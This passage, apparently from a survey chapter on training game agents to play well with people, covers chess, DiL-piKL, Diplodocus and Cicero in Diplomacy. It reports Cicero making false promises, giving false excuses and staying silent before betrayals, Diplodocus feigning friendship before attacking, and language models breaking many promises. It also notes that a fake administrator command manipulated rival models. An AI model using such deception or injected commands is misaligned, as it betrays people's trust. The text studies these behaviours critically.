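*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a program trained on 91 million Lichess games to predict people's moves, thinking time and resignations. It predicted 55.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the Maia networks. Allie also searches longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer. Maia and several versions of Allie were tested in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. With this adaptive search, Allie's skill was within 49 Elo points of its opponents' on average, across a wide range of ratings. A well-matched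 opponent may be pleasant and useful to practise with, but the study's measure of skill does not show whether people understood Allie's moves.

### Playing with a weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more demanding test, which counts a strong agent's actions as interpretable if a weaker agent can follow them up effectively. The experiments use two team versions of chess. In "tag team", a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses a move for a piece of that type. The weak partner is the Maia network for the 1100 band, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile.

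The opposing team pairs Leela, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, with an identical weak partner. One challenger, Tree, is Maia with tree search, the same method Jacob and colleagues used. Tree scores 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess. With the weak partner, it beat Leela's team in both games, and its 60% score in hand and brain was the best of any challenger there. Resemblance alone was not enough, since the team scored only 40% in hand and brain when Maia also took the strong partner's role.

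The result shows that an agent can give up a great deal of strength and become a better teammate. But the way Tree won weakens the case that it succeeded by being intelligible to its partner. In tag team, it helped its partner and also led the opposing weak player into mistakes. In hand and brain, its choice of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse than with no guidance. When it overruled its partner's preferred piece, however, the opponents' next move lowered their win probability by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 3.8 points when Leela did the same. Tree's modelling of weak players seems to have been at least as useful for trapping them as for helping them.

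The benefit also depended on knowing the partner's style. Hamade and colleagues tested another agent, which looks two moves ahead using a model of the other players. They tested it with networks that imitate 23 individual Lichess players, but its only model of them was the general Maia model. Its median score in tag team fell from 66.5% to 53.3%, though it still won significantly with 18 of the 23. A third agent, trained by reinforcement learning alongside Maia, lost when its partner was a weakened version of Stockfish with about the same skill as Maia but a very different style. An agent trained with the weakened Stockfish also failed with Maia.

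All the partners in these experiments were programs, and Hamade and colleagues name trials with human players as the next step. Such a trial could stop a game midway and have a person take over from the agent, or ask people to predict the agent's next move and explain the plan behind it. Comparing an anchored agent with an unanchored one of equal strength would show whether the anchor makes play easier to follow. Their strength has to match because a weaker program may be easier to follow only because its plans are shorter.

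## Self-play with a range of anchor strengths in Diplomacy

The piKL agents for Diplomacy relied on networks that had learned only from human games, so errors in those networks limited what the search could find. Self-play can improve the networks, but in Diplomacy, an agent that starts self-play from a human policy becomes less compatible with human players as training continues.

### Drift after a human start

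DipNet, the imitation program from the first section, gave an early sign of this. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), which introduced DipNet, also describes a version trained further by self-play. DipNet had learned from human games to coordinate support orders with other players, and self-play seemed to weaken this ability.

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues tracked the decline during training. They started two agents from networks trained on human games. Each agent has a proposal network, which suggests orders to consider, and a value network, which estimates every player's final score from a given position. One agent used its updated proposals in its training games. The other kept using the original human proposals in training and used updated ones only in the test games. The table shows a single agent's score against six copies of SearchBot or DipNet, both of which learned from human games.

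| Training updates | Updated proposals, against SearchBot | Human proposals, against SearchBot | Updated proposals, against DipNet | Human proposals, against DipNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | – | 36.3% | – | 45.6% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% | 34.3% | 30.6% | 41.4% |
| 300,000 | 18.6% | 28.4% | 25.3% | 35.9% |

Both agents did worse with more training. The standard errors are 2 to 2.6 points, so chance could explain the first agent's small decline against SearchBot. Chance is less likely to explain the second agent's results, since its score fell 8 points against SearchBot and 10 against DipNet. Human proposals evidently helped, presumably because the training games contained mostly orders that people might give. But the agent could still learn to choose among those orders differently from people.

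When the second agent used human proposals during the test games instead, it scored 25.7% against SearchBot after 50,000 updates, about ten points less than with updated proposals. Updated proposals therefore made the agent stronger during play, but using them in training led it away from human conventions.

A human start influences training only at the beginning. After that, the networks learn from games among copies, and no term in the loss depends on human play. Suppose people sometimes offer an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit that is in no danger. If the copies stop making this gesture because it gains them nothing, the networks no longer practise responding to it and may lose the ability to interpret it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found similar drift in a driving simulator, where the KL divergence from human behaviour kept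 rising throughout training when there was no penalty.

Lerer and Peysakhovich had already proposed keeping human data in the loss. In their method, observationally augmented self-play, each update aims both to earn more reward and to better predict a sample of observed actions. The agent can learn which convention to follow even when the sample is too small to train a good clone. The method also found conventions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches because few starting points lead to them.

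### A population of types

In piKL, a single value of λ determines how closely both the agent and its simulated opponents follow human play. A high value makes the simulated opponents realistic but the agent weak. Lowering λ strengthens the agent, but the agent then models everyone else as optimising as hard as it does.

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) separate the two jobs with DiL-piKL, short for "distributional lambda piKL". In every round of the search, each simulated player draws a λ from a fixed probability distribution and follows the piKL policy for that value. The players know the distribution but not one another's draws. Each λ represents a type of player, from nearly human to nearly reward-maximising.

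A mixture of types can describe behaviour that no single λ can. In the three-action example from the previous section, people choose the best action 1% of the time, a slightly worse one 60% of the time and a worthless one 39% of the time. Suppose half the players have λ = 1 and half have λ = 0.01. On average, they choose the best action 51% of the time and the worthless one 11% of the time. A single λ of about 0.5 also puts 11% on the worthless action, but only 2% on the best one. The mixture lets the agent prepare both for opponents who find an unusual strong move and for opponents who blunder.

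When the search ends, the agent chooses its real orders using its own low λ. The simulated opponents do not have access to this value, so they respond to a player who might be of any type, as people do when they face a stranger. Several familiar designs correspond to particular settings for the opponents and the agent.

| λ of the simulated players | λ of the agent's own orders | Resulting policy |
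|---|---|---|
| Any | Very high | A copy of human play |
| Very high | Zero | A best response to the copy |
| Zero | Zero | An equilibrium without an anchor |
| A range of values | Low | DiL-piKL |

A best response to the clone of human play avoids the clone's mistakes and the unfamiliar conventions of an unanchored equilibrium. But it can learn to exploit mistakes that the clone makes more often than people do.

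Suppose a cloned neighbour leaves a supply centre undefended 20% of the time, whereas people do so 5% of the time. Attacking gives the agent an expected score of 0.27 if the centre is undefended and 0.17 if it is defended. A safe order gives 0.18 either way. Against the clone, the attack's expected score is 0.2 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.19, so the best response is to attack. Against people, it is only 0.175, so the safe order is better.

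Now suppose the neighbour loses 0.1 on average by making the mistake. A simulated neighbour with λ = 0.1 makes it 8.4% of the time, because the penalised search multiplies the clone's odds of 1 to 4 by exp(−1). A neighbour with λ = 0.01 almost never makes it. If the two types are equally common, the average is 4.2%, the attack is worth about 0.174, and the agent chooses the safe order. Bakhtin and colleagues explain their method's advantage in the same way, saying that people are less likely than the clone to play very poor moves and that the mixture keeps the agent from fitting its play too closely to the clone.

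They also prove that, over many rounds of search, each type's average penalised reward approaches what the best single policy would have earned in hindsight. In two-player zero-sum games, the policies in the latest round converge to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game, in which each type plays its best reply to the opponent's mixture of types. Jacob and colleagues' theorem covered only the average over all rounds. The guaranteed convergence is slower when λ is small, and this convergence result does not extend to seven players.

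### The training loop

The full method, RL-DiL-piKL, uses this search to generate the training data for self-play. The agents it produced are called Diplodocus. Their proposal and value networks both start from networks trained on about 46,000 games from the website webDiplomacy, with orders taken only from the higher-rated half of the players. The anchor is the original imitation policy, which stays fixed throughout training. Apart from these human elements and the new search, the loop closely follows DORA's:

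1. The proposal network supplies up to 50 candidate sets of orders for each of the seven players.
2. DiL-piKL runs for 256 rounds on these candidates, using the value network to judge the positions they lead to.
3. To continue the game, the program draws a λ and plays orders from the policy that the search found for it. With 10% probability, it explores by playing a random candidate instead.
4. The program stores the position, the policies from the search and the estimated scores in a buffer.
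5. Separate processes train both networks on samples from the buffer and regularly send the new versions back to the machines that play the games.

For a position *s*, the value network learns to predict

r(s) + γ Σ σ(a) V(f(s, a)).

Here *a* is a combination of orders for all seven players, σ(a) is its probability according to the search, and f(s, a) is the position that follows. V is the network's estimate, r is any reward received at *s*, and γ is the discount factor. The loss is half the squared difference between this target and the current estimate. Summing over every combination would take too long, so the program samples them.

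The proposal network's loss is

−Σ σᵢ(a) ln πᵢ(a),

summed over each player *i* and that player's candidate orders *a*. This is the loss used to imitate people, with the search's policy in place of human moves.

The proposal network learns from the policies of randomly drawn types, so it keeps suggesting both the humanlike orders of high-λ players and the optimised orders of low-λ players. This let Bakhtin and colleagues update the proposals during training without the severe drift of the earlier agents. The variety of types also removed the need for a separate procedure to discover new orders, which DORA had required.

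The value network learns how games turn out when fairly competent, humanlike players continue them. A network trained only on human results can give inaccurate values to positions that require precise play. One example is a "stalemate line", a row of units that support one another so that no attack can break through. If the players in the training data often make mistakes when holding such a line, the network will undervalue it.

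Most of the benefit of DiL-piKL comes from using it in training. When Bakhtin and colleagues used it during play with networks trained only by imitation, it improved the score little, if at all, over Hedge, the unpenalised search. DiL-piKL helped a great deal during play when the networks had also trained with it.

### Anchor strengths in training and play

The researchers trained two versions of the agent, each with two types of player. Diplodocus-Low used a wide range of λ, and Diplodocus-High used a narrow one. Both used the same settings in the test games.

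| Stage | λ of the simulated players | λ of the agent's own orders |
|---|---|---|
| Training, Diplodocus-Low | 0.0001 or 0.1 | Drawn from the same two values |
| Training, Diplodocus-High | 0.01 or 0.1 | Drawn from the same two values |
| Test games, first turn | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Test games, later turns | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 | 0.0001 |

In the test games, the simulated players draw each of the four values with equal probability. The higher values on the first turn make the agent's openings more varied and closer to those that people play. Every game begins from the same position, so an agent that almost always chose the action with the highest estimated value would tend to repeat the same opening.

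After the first turn, the anchor has very little direct influence on the agent's own orders. If people choose one order 60 times as often as another, that preference offsets a disadvantage of only 0.0004 in expected score at λ = 0.0001, and 0.04 at λ = 0.01. Diplodocus's compatibility with people must therefore come mainly from the orders it considers, its forecasts of other players and its value network. All three still depend on the anchor through training or the simulated opponents.

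### Human-move prediction during training

To measure drift, Bakhtin and colleagues repeatedly tested how often each agent's proposal network gave its highest probability to the orders the human player had chosen. The test used about 630 human games that the imitation network had not seen. They also measured each agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot, which combines human-trained networks with unpenalised search.

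Two agents trained without a penalty, DORA and DNVI, moved away from human play as training continued. DNVI, a retrained version of the earlier agent, started from human networks and updated its proposals. Diplodocus-High's score rose considerably while its prediction accuracy stayed high, and it did far better than DORA and DNVI on both measures.

The accuracy curves measure the proposal network's predictions, not the orders the full agent plays. In Diplodocus-High, that network learned to imitate a mixture that included a nearly human type, so part of its accuracy comes from that training. The researchers did not report how well the finished agent's choices, made at λ = 0.0001, predict human orders.

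### Tests against other programs

The first full comparison used a population of eight programs. For every game, the researchers drew all seven players at random from these eight and the agent under test. They ran 1,000 games for each agent. The table gives the average scores, each with a standard error of about one point.

| Agent | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | RL-DiL-piKL, wide range of λ | 29% |
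| Diplodocus-High | RL-DiL-piKL, narrow range of λ | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Human start, human proposals during training | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to the cloned policy | 18% |
| DNVI | Human start, updated proposals | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Unpenalised search with human-trained networks | 14% |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% |
| FPPI-2 | Self-play designed to reduce drift | 9% |
| SearchBot | Short search with human-trained networks | 7% |

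BRBot trained in almost the same way as Diplodocus, except that in each training game one player maximised reward without a penalty and the other six followed the cloned policy. It scored ten points below Diplodocus-High, which is evidence that modelling the opponents accurately takes more than a cloned policy. FPPI-2 and SearchBot used older networks, so their scores reflect differences in network as well as method.

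The population probably favoured Diplodocus because five of the eight programs used DiL-piKL themselves, and one of those had also trained with it. Diplodocus therefore often faced opponents that behaved much as its search modelled them. Human players might not fit that model so well, so the researchers also tested Diplodocus with people.

### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues recruited 62 players, from beginners to experts, through webDiplomacy and Diplomacy mailing lists. Each of the 200 games had six people and one agent. Diplodocus-High, Diplodocus-Low, BRBot and DORA played 50 games each. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organisers paid the people by the hour so that nobody could earn more by colluding.

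Players had five minutes per turn. Games could end at random in any game year from 1909 onward, and the agents had trained with the same rule. A contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early, and the researchers corrected the error when they found it.

The ranking covers the four agents and the 39 people who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which account for the opponents' strength and the country each player received. Playing France, for example, was worth about 100 Elo points more than playing England.

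| Player | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score, with standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| Second-ranked person | 4 | 138 | 22% ± 9% | 7 |
| Third-ranked person | 5 | 136 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

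Both versions of Diplodocus averaged nearly twice an equal share of 14.3%, or about three standard errors above it. Only two people had higher averages, 35% from two games and 29% from one. But Diplodocus-High was only 19 Elo points above the best-ranked person, which corresponds to odds about 12% better, and that person played just 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group, but say the results do not conclusively show that it is better than the best human players.

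They are equally careful about BRBot. Its average score was four points below Diplodocus-High's, but the standard error of that difference is nearly six points. With results this variable, each agent would need to play roughly 400 games for a four-point gap to reach two standard errors. The population test showed a much clearer difference between the two methods, but it used programs rather than people. Against people, a best response to the clone may be nearly as good as the full method.

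The case against self-play without human data is stronger. DORA scored 14 points less than Diplodocus-High, a difference of almost three standard errors. It still earned close to an equal share, so it was roughly an average player in this group.

### Judgements by three experts

Bakhtin and colleagues asked three Diplomacy experts to review tournament games, because a score does not show whether an agent cooperated well or just took advantage of mistakes. Each expert reviewed a different set of 28 games, one per country from each of the four agents, with no games shared between experts. Neutral labels hid which agent the experts were judging.

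| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Most humanlike agent | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Agent they would most like to cooperate with | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus every time, but they disagreed sharply about the two versions. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while Expert 2 called it very weak and thought it abandoned its own position for doubtful adventures. Expert 2 considered Diplodocus-High very good at cooperating, but Expert 1 thought it made little effort to cooperate and named it the agent they would least like to work with. Seven games per agent is a small sample, and some of the disagreement may come from the experts seeing different games.

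Their comments on the other agents are more consistent. All three rated DORA poor overall, and the two who discussed its choice of enemies said it picked too many fights. Expert 1 noticed that it seemed to expect people to make the best move, even though a player who has been attacked may want revenge. BRBot sent many signals of friendship, but it often sent them to everyone at once, so the other players could learn nothing about its intentions from them. Expert 3 said that its support orders sometimes even suggested that another player could take its supply centres. BRBot had trained with clones that do not adjust to its plans, which may explain why it never learned to signal clearly.

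The experts judged finished games and did not play alongside an agent they could identify. "Cooperate" also had more than one meaning. Expert 1 liked Diplodocus-Low partly because it changed alliances for predictable reasons, which a partner could exploit.

### An anchored search as a teacher

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) built a later agent by training a language model on the results of anchored search. They had DipNet play games and ran piKL-hedge with DipNet's policy as the anchor, then trained the model to reproduce the resulting policy, one unit's order at a time. They estimate that this took 1.5% of the data used for Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that also negotiates in natural language.

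In a population of five programs, DipLLM scored 23.0%, Cicero 20.8%, DNVI 6.6% and DORA 5.7%. DNVI and DORA, the two agents trained by self-play without an anchor, again did badly, but they normally rely on search, which none of the programs used in this test. Xu and colleagues did not include Diplodocus or test DipLLM with people. Their results show that a language model can learn a strong policy from anchored search, but not that the policy remains compatible with human players.

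### How the types differ from a league

Like a league, DiL-piKL prepares the agent for a mixture of opponents instead of one. But its types share the same two networks and differ only in λ, so adding a type takes much less compute than adding an exploiter to a league, where each opponent is a separate network. The set of types also never grows and doesn't preserve earlier versions of the agent, so only the fixed anchor keeps old behaviour available.

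The types also differ only in how far they will depart from human play to gain reward. Two people who make equally good moves but prefer different alliances do not count as different types, although the cloned policy may represent both styles. A league can contain many more strategies.

None of the types tries to find the agent's weaknesses. A low-λ player pursues its own score against six others and attacks the agent only when that seems the best use of its units. Bakhtin and colleagues report no test with an exploiter trained against Diplodocus. The tournament could not substitute for such a test, because people did not know which player was the agent and could not practise against it.

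The experts' reviews suggest a weakness that such an exploiter might target first. Expert 3 found that Diplodocus-High often tried to ally with a player who was attacking it and kept proposing the same alliance after that player declined. An opponent who knew this could keep attacking while the agent continued to offer help.

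## Cicero and negotiation in natural language

In the full game of Diplomacy, players exchange private messages before giving their orders, and their agreements are not binding. Diplodocus could signal only through its orders, but Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, negotiates in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero as the first agent to reach human level in the full game.

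In earlier experiments, agents that learned to bargain with copies of themselves succeeded at the task but drifted into language that people could not interpret. A language model trained only to imitate human messages writes readable English, but its messages may not fit any sensible plan. In Cicero, a planner chooses the orders and a language model writes messages about them.

### Linking messages to orders

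The planner gives the language model an "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. The developers trained the model on internet text and then on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy. For each message, the model received the board, the earlier conversation and an intent, and learned to predict what the person had written.

The game records do not contain players' intents, so the developers had to infer them. A player's final orders are a poor guide, because the player may have lied or changed plans after writing a message. The developers therefore trained another network to predict orders from dialogue, using only turns that seemed honest. They estimated how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, and removed the 5% of turns most likely to draw one (Brown, Dinan and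 colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

This network then labelled every message with the orders it implied, as if both players had agreed to them. It therefore usually paired a false promise of support with the promised support, not with the attack that followed. The language model could learn to match its words to its intent even from lies. Two expert players on the team rated messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83% for a model that saw the board but received no intent.

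### One turn from start to finish

In one of the developers' examples, Cicero plays France and is fighting England, although both would benefit from stopping.

Cicero begins by predicting what each of the other six players will do. For each player, its anchor policy is a clone of human play that takes into account the board and Cicero's conversation with that player. Cicero then runs DiL-piKL, the search with a range of anchor strengths, from this anchor for itself and the other player. The forecast reflects both what people usually do after such a conversation and what would benefit the player. Cicero has no separate way of detecting lies, so it discounts a promise mainly when breaking it would benefit the player who made it. The other players also coordinate in conversations that Cicero cannot see, so it draws 1,000 combinations of their orders and gives more weight to those whose orders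 fit together.

Cicero then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + λ ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

Here u(a) is the expected score against the predicted orders, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose *a* after the same dialogue. The estimates of u come from self-play that penalized deviations from human play. This training included no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much compute.

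Next, Cicero decides what to propose to England. It considers orders that England is likely to give and that a person might suggest, and picks the ones best for itself. A network that imitates people fills in both players' orders for later turns.

The language model writes candidate messages from this intent, and several filters check them. In the tournament games, a group of 16 classifiers rejected 53% of candidates as probable nonsense. Another filter rejected 19% because they made Cicero's intended orders seem less likely. When the choice of message matters enough, a third filter estimates how each of eight candidates would affect the recipient's orders and discards the three worst for Cicero.

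In the example, Cicero asks England, "Do you want to call this fight off?" Its plan then depends on which of three possible replies England gives.

| England's reply | Cicero's response |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet also withdraws | Predicts an 85% chance that England retreats, withdraws its fleet and starts to move armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it does not trust France | Predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
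| Agrees, but only if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because leaving would make it too vulnerable |

Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. When negotiation ends, it gives the orders from its latest plan.

### Results in 40 anonymous games

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8% of the points, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. Part of the gap in average scores arises because the seven players in each game divide a fixed total, so a higher score for Cicero lowers the average of the other six. Cicero's average was 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

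The players did not know that one of them was a program. In earlier games without dialogue, some people had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it, so the developers revealed Cicero's identity only after the study. No in-game message showed that anyone suspected Cicero, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, because hurried people make similar ones.

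The results show that the whole system played well with people, but not how much the negotiation contributed, because the league did not include a version of Cicero with the same planner but no messages.

### How a truthful message can become a broken promise

Cicero writes about the orders it currently intends to give, which its developers chose partly to maximise its honesty. Training on the inferred intents helps the language model match its messages to those orders, and the filter for contradictions catches some of the remaining errors. In a validation set of 1,013 messages, 20 contradicted their intent, and the filter caught 13 of them.

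These measures apply when Cicero writes a message, but its plan can change afterwards. Suppose Cicero promises England that it will leave the English Channel, and Germany then offers to support an attack on England. The planner has no rule that holds Cicero to its promise. The promise directly affects Cicero's own choice only through the anchor, which reflects how people act after such a conversation.

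If people keep a promise like this nine times out of ten, the anchor adds 0.003 × ln 9 = 0.0066 to the relative value of keeping it. Cicero will then break the promise if attacking raises its expected score by more than two thirds of a percentage point. If people keep it 99 times out of 100, the threshold rises to 1.4 points. This calculation gives little weight to the damage to trust, because Cicero does not model how its messages affect relationships over the rest of the game. Promises about later turns are even less reliable, since the planner does not choose those orders.

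Cicero could warn England that its plan has changed, but the filter that estimates each message's value can reject a warning that would help England defend itself. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that it generally did not lie about its plans but stopped writing to players it was about to attack. He says the candidate messages were honest about the attack, so the value filter rejected them all. The published version of that filter discards only three of eight candidates, so other parts of the system probably contributed to the silence.

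After making a move that a partner disliked, Cicero often apologised and wrote that it had not seen the partner's message in time. Partners often accepted this and kept working with Cicero. Zijlstra presumes the excuse came from the training data, where people often write it after a silence. Cicero's intents specify only orders, so matching messages to them cannot prevent false statements about why it acted or what it had read.

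### The charge of deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, accuse Cicero of being "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition covers patterns of behaviour and does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. They support the charge with examples from game transcripts and from the developers' accounts:

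- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded that area. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it.
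- After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's developers write that control by the planner made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledge that some messages contradicted its plans. Park and colleagues quote a stronger claim by one of the developers, Mike Lewis, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". Zijlstra gives a strategic reason for its honesty. Each lie makes other players less willing to trust the liar, so lying works in Diplomacy only if it is rare.

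A change of plan could explain the second and third examples. Park and colleagues argue that it cannot explain the first, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it made the promise to England. This is a serious objection to the claim that Cicero never set out to betray anyone, but the transcript does not show the intent behind each message. Cicero may have dropped the attack and then returned to it, or the promise may have been about a later turn that the planner did not control. The message could also have contradicted Cicero's intent and still passed the filter. A record of Cicero's intents during that turn could settle the question. England was misled either way, but we cannot tell from selected examples how often Cicero misled people.

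A simpler explanation for the girlfriend message is that the language model had learned small talk from people who really did take phone calls and have partners. The developers blocked about 100 words and phrases after noticing that the model invented details about its personal life, but such a list can't cover everything a person might say about themselves.

### Games with people who knew about the agent

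In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games to measure Cicero's communication separately from its strategy. Each game had two to four human players, who knew they would face a program, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Before each negotiation, the human players entered the orders they planned to give. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies.

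Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong. A comparison by country is therefore more informative. With each of the seven countries, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did, though the gap ranged from 0.2 centres for Italy to 6.9 for Austria.

The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. Copies that exchanged only messages about game actions finished with 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference that chance could easily explain. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. This suggests that Cicero's strength comes mostly from its planner. But copies with the same planner can often predict one another without messages, so messages may matter more in games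 with people.

To measure persuasion, the researchers counted how often a player adopted a suggested order that was not in their original plan. To measure deception, they used a program that compared the orders promised in a message with the orders the sender gave.

| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
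| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. They also broke more commitments per message, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as evidence that Cicero is less deceptive than people. However, Cicero sent about twice as many messages per seat. The program flagged about 1.3 broken commitments per seat for Cicero and 1.4 for people, so a person playing a whole game would find little difference.

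The program is also inaccurate. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only about half of the commitments it flagged as broken had been broken, and it missed 29% of the broken commitments. It detects promises about particular moves but not false offers of alliance, and it counts an honest change of plan as a broken commitment.

People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are weak evidence that Cicero lied more, because people correctly identified only five of the lies that other people told them. People also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to one another. Cicero had passed as human when nobody was looking for a program, but people who knew to look could usually tell which players were programs by the end of a game.

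Park and colleagues and Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Park and colleagues searched the original games for cases in which Cicero misled someone, broadly defined. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often Cicero's stated moves differed from its orders in new games and compared that rate with people's. An agent can break fewer commitments per message than people do and still carry out an elaborate betrayal. Comparing stated moves with orders would also miss the girlfriend message, the false excuse about an unread message, and any plan that Cicero hid by staying silent.

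### What human records teach an agent

Human Diplomacy records contain alliances, bargaining and betrayal. A penalty for departing from human play makes an agent more likely to use all of these in the situations where people do. The penalty discourages dishonesty only to the extent that people avoid it, and it also discourages honesty in situations where people are rarely honest. Cicero's truthfulness came mainly from linking its messages to its planned orders, not from this penalty.

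Cicero uses its anchor policy both to predict other players and to guide its own play. For prediction, the anchor should reflect how often people break promises, or Cicero will overestimate how often they will keep their word. For Cicero's own play, a designer who wants honesty would prefer an anchor in which players keep their promises. Separate anchors could serve the two purposes, but Cicero could still break a promise when the gain was large enough.

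An agent can also betray people without using language. Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus signalled friendship by repeatedly supporting his units. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack.

Later work has trained language models to negotiate more like people. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how often people and language models used eight tactics, such as building rapport, apologising and discussing moves. They then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the sender gained supply centres. Training brought the models' mix of tactics closer to people's, especially for rapport, compliments and apologies. But a successful betrayal also gains supply centres, so the training messages may include some of the most effective lies.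 They did not test whether the trained models won more games or kept their promises.

### General-purpose language models

Researchers have also tested language models that had no special training in Diplomacy. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three of the models tested, o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, could win a minimal single-player version within 20 game years. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) made the full game easier for models to follow by describing each unit's surroundings in text and listing its legal orders. With this help, even a 24-billion-parameter model could reliably complete games.

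Duffy and colleagues had each model play 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small. The score combines how long a player survives and how many supply centres it holds, with a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6 and the smaller Mistral-Small 31.1. The gap between the first two could easily be due to chance, but when players could not talk, o3 led Kimi-K2 by a significant 3.1 points. They suggest that o3's good relationships in the full game made it reluctant to take territory from allies.

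The prompts also had a large effect. Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France when the prompts strongly urged it to attack, but only three of ten with the basic prompts. None of these games involved people or Cicero, so the results do not show whether general-purpose models can match either.

In a separate test, the researchers told a model playing Turkey to use a particular method to win over six hostile players, all controlled by Mistral-Small. They counted how often a player stopped treating Turkey as an enemy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and both lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator command succeeded 31% of the time, which suggests that an agent negotiating with other programs needs protection against hidden instructions as well as false promises.

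Duffy and colleagues also used GPT-4o to identify promises and judge whether four models kept them, in eight games per model. Average rates of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. These figures are not comparable with the rates of around 1% for Cicero and people, because those are shares of all messages, including messages that contain no promises.

Some broken promises were mistakes rather than betrayals. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. The researchers see this as a sign that models keep the promises that require them to give up the least. But support orders are also the hardest to write correctly, and the untrained models often got them wrong. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. Because a model that tried to help but wrote an invalid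 order would count as breaking its promise, a better test would separate failed attempts from valid orders that contradict the promise.

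## Opponent and partner pools built without human data

Diplodocus and Cicero learned human habits from tens of thousands of recorded games, but most tasks have no such records. A designer can instead train an agent with many different artificial partners and hope that people resemble some of them. In the two-driver example from the first section, a pool split evenly between left and right does not show which side people choose, so an agent that meets a driver only once still has to guess. An agent that meets the same driver ten times and remembers what happened can guess at the first meeting and copy the driver's side after that. With a driver who never changes sides, it averages 9.5 points out of 10, whereas an agent without memory averages 5. Training with a mixed pool rewards an agent for adapting in this way.

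### Partner models in Overcooked

Researchers often test how well agents cooperate with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it in a dish. Both receive the same reward for each soup, and they easily get in each other's way.

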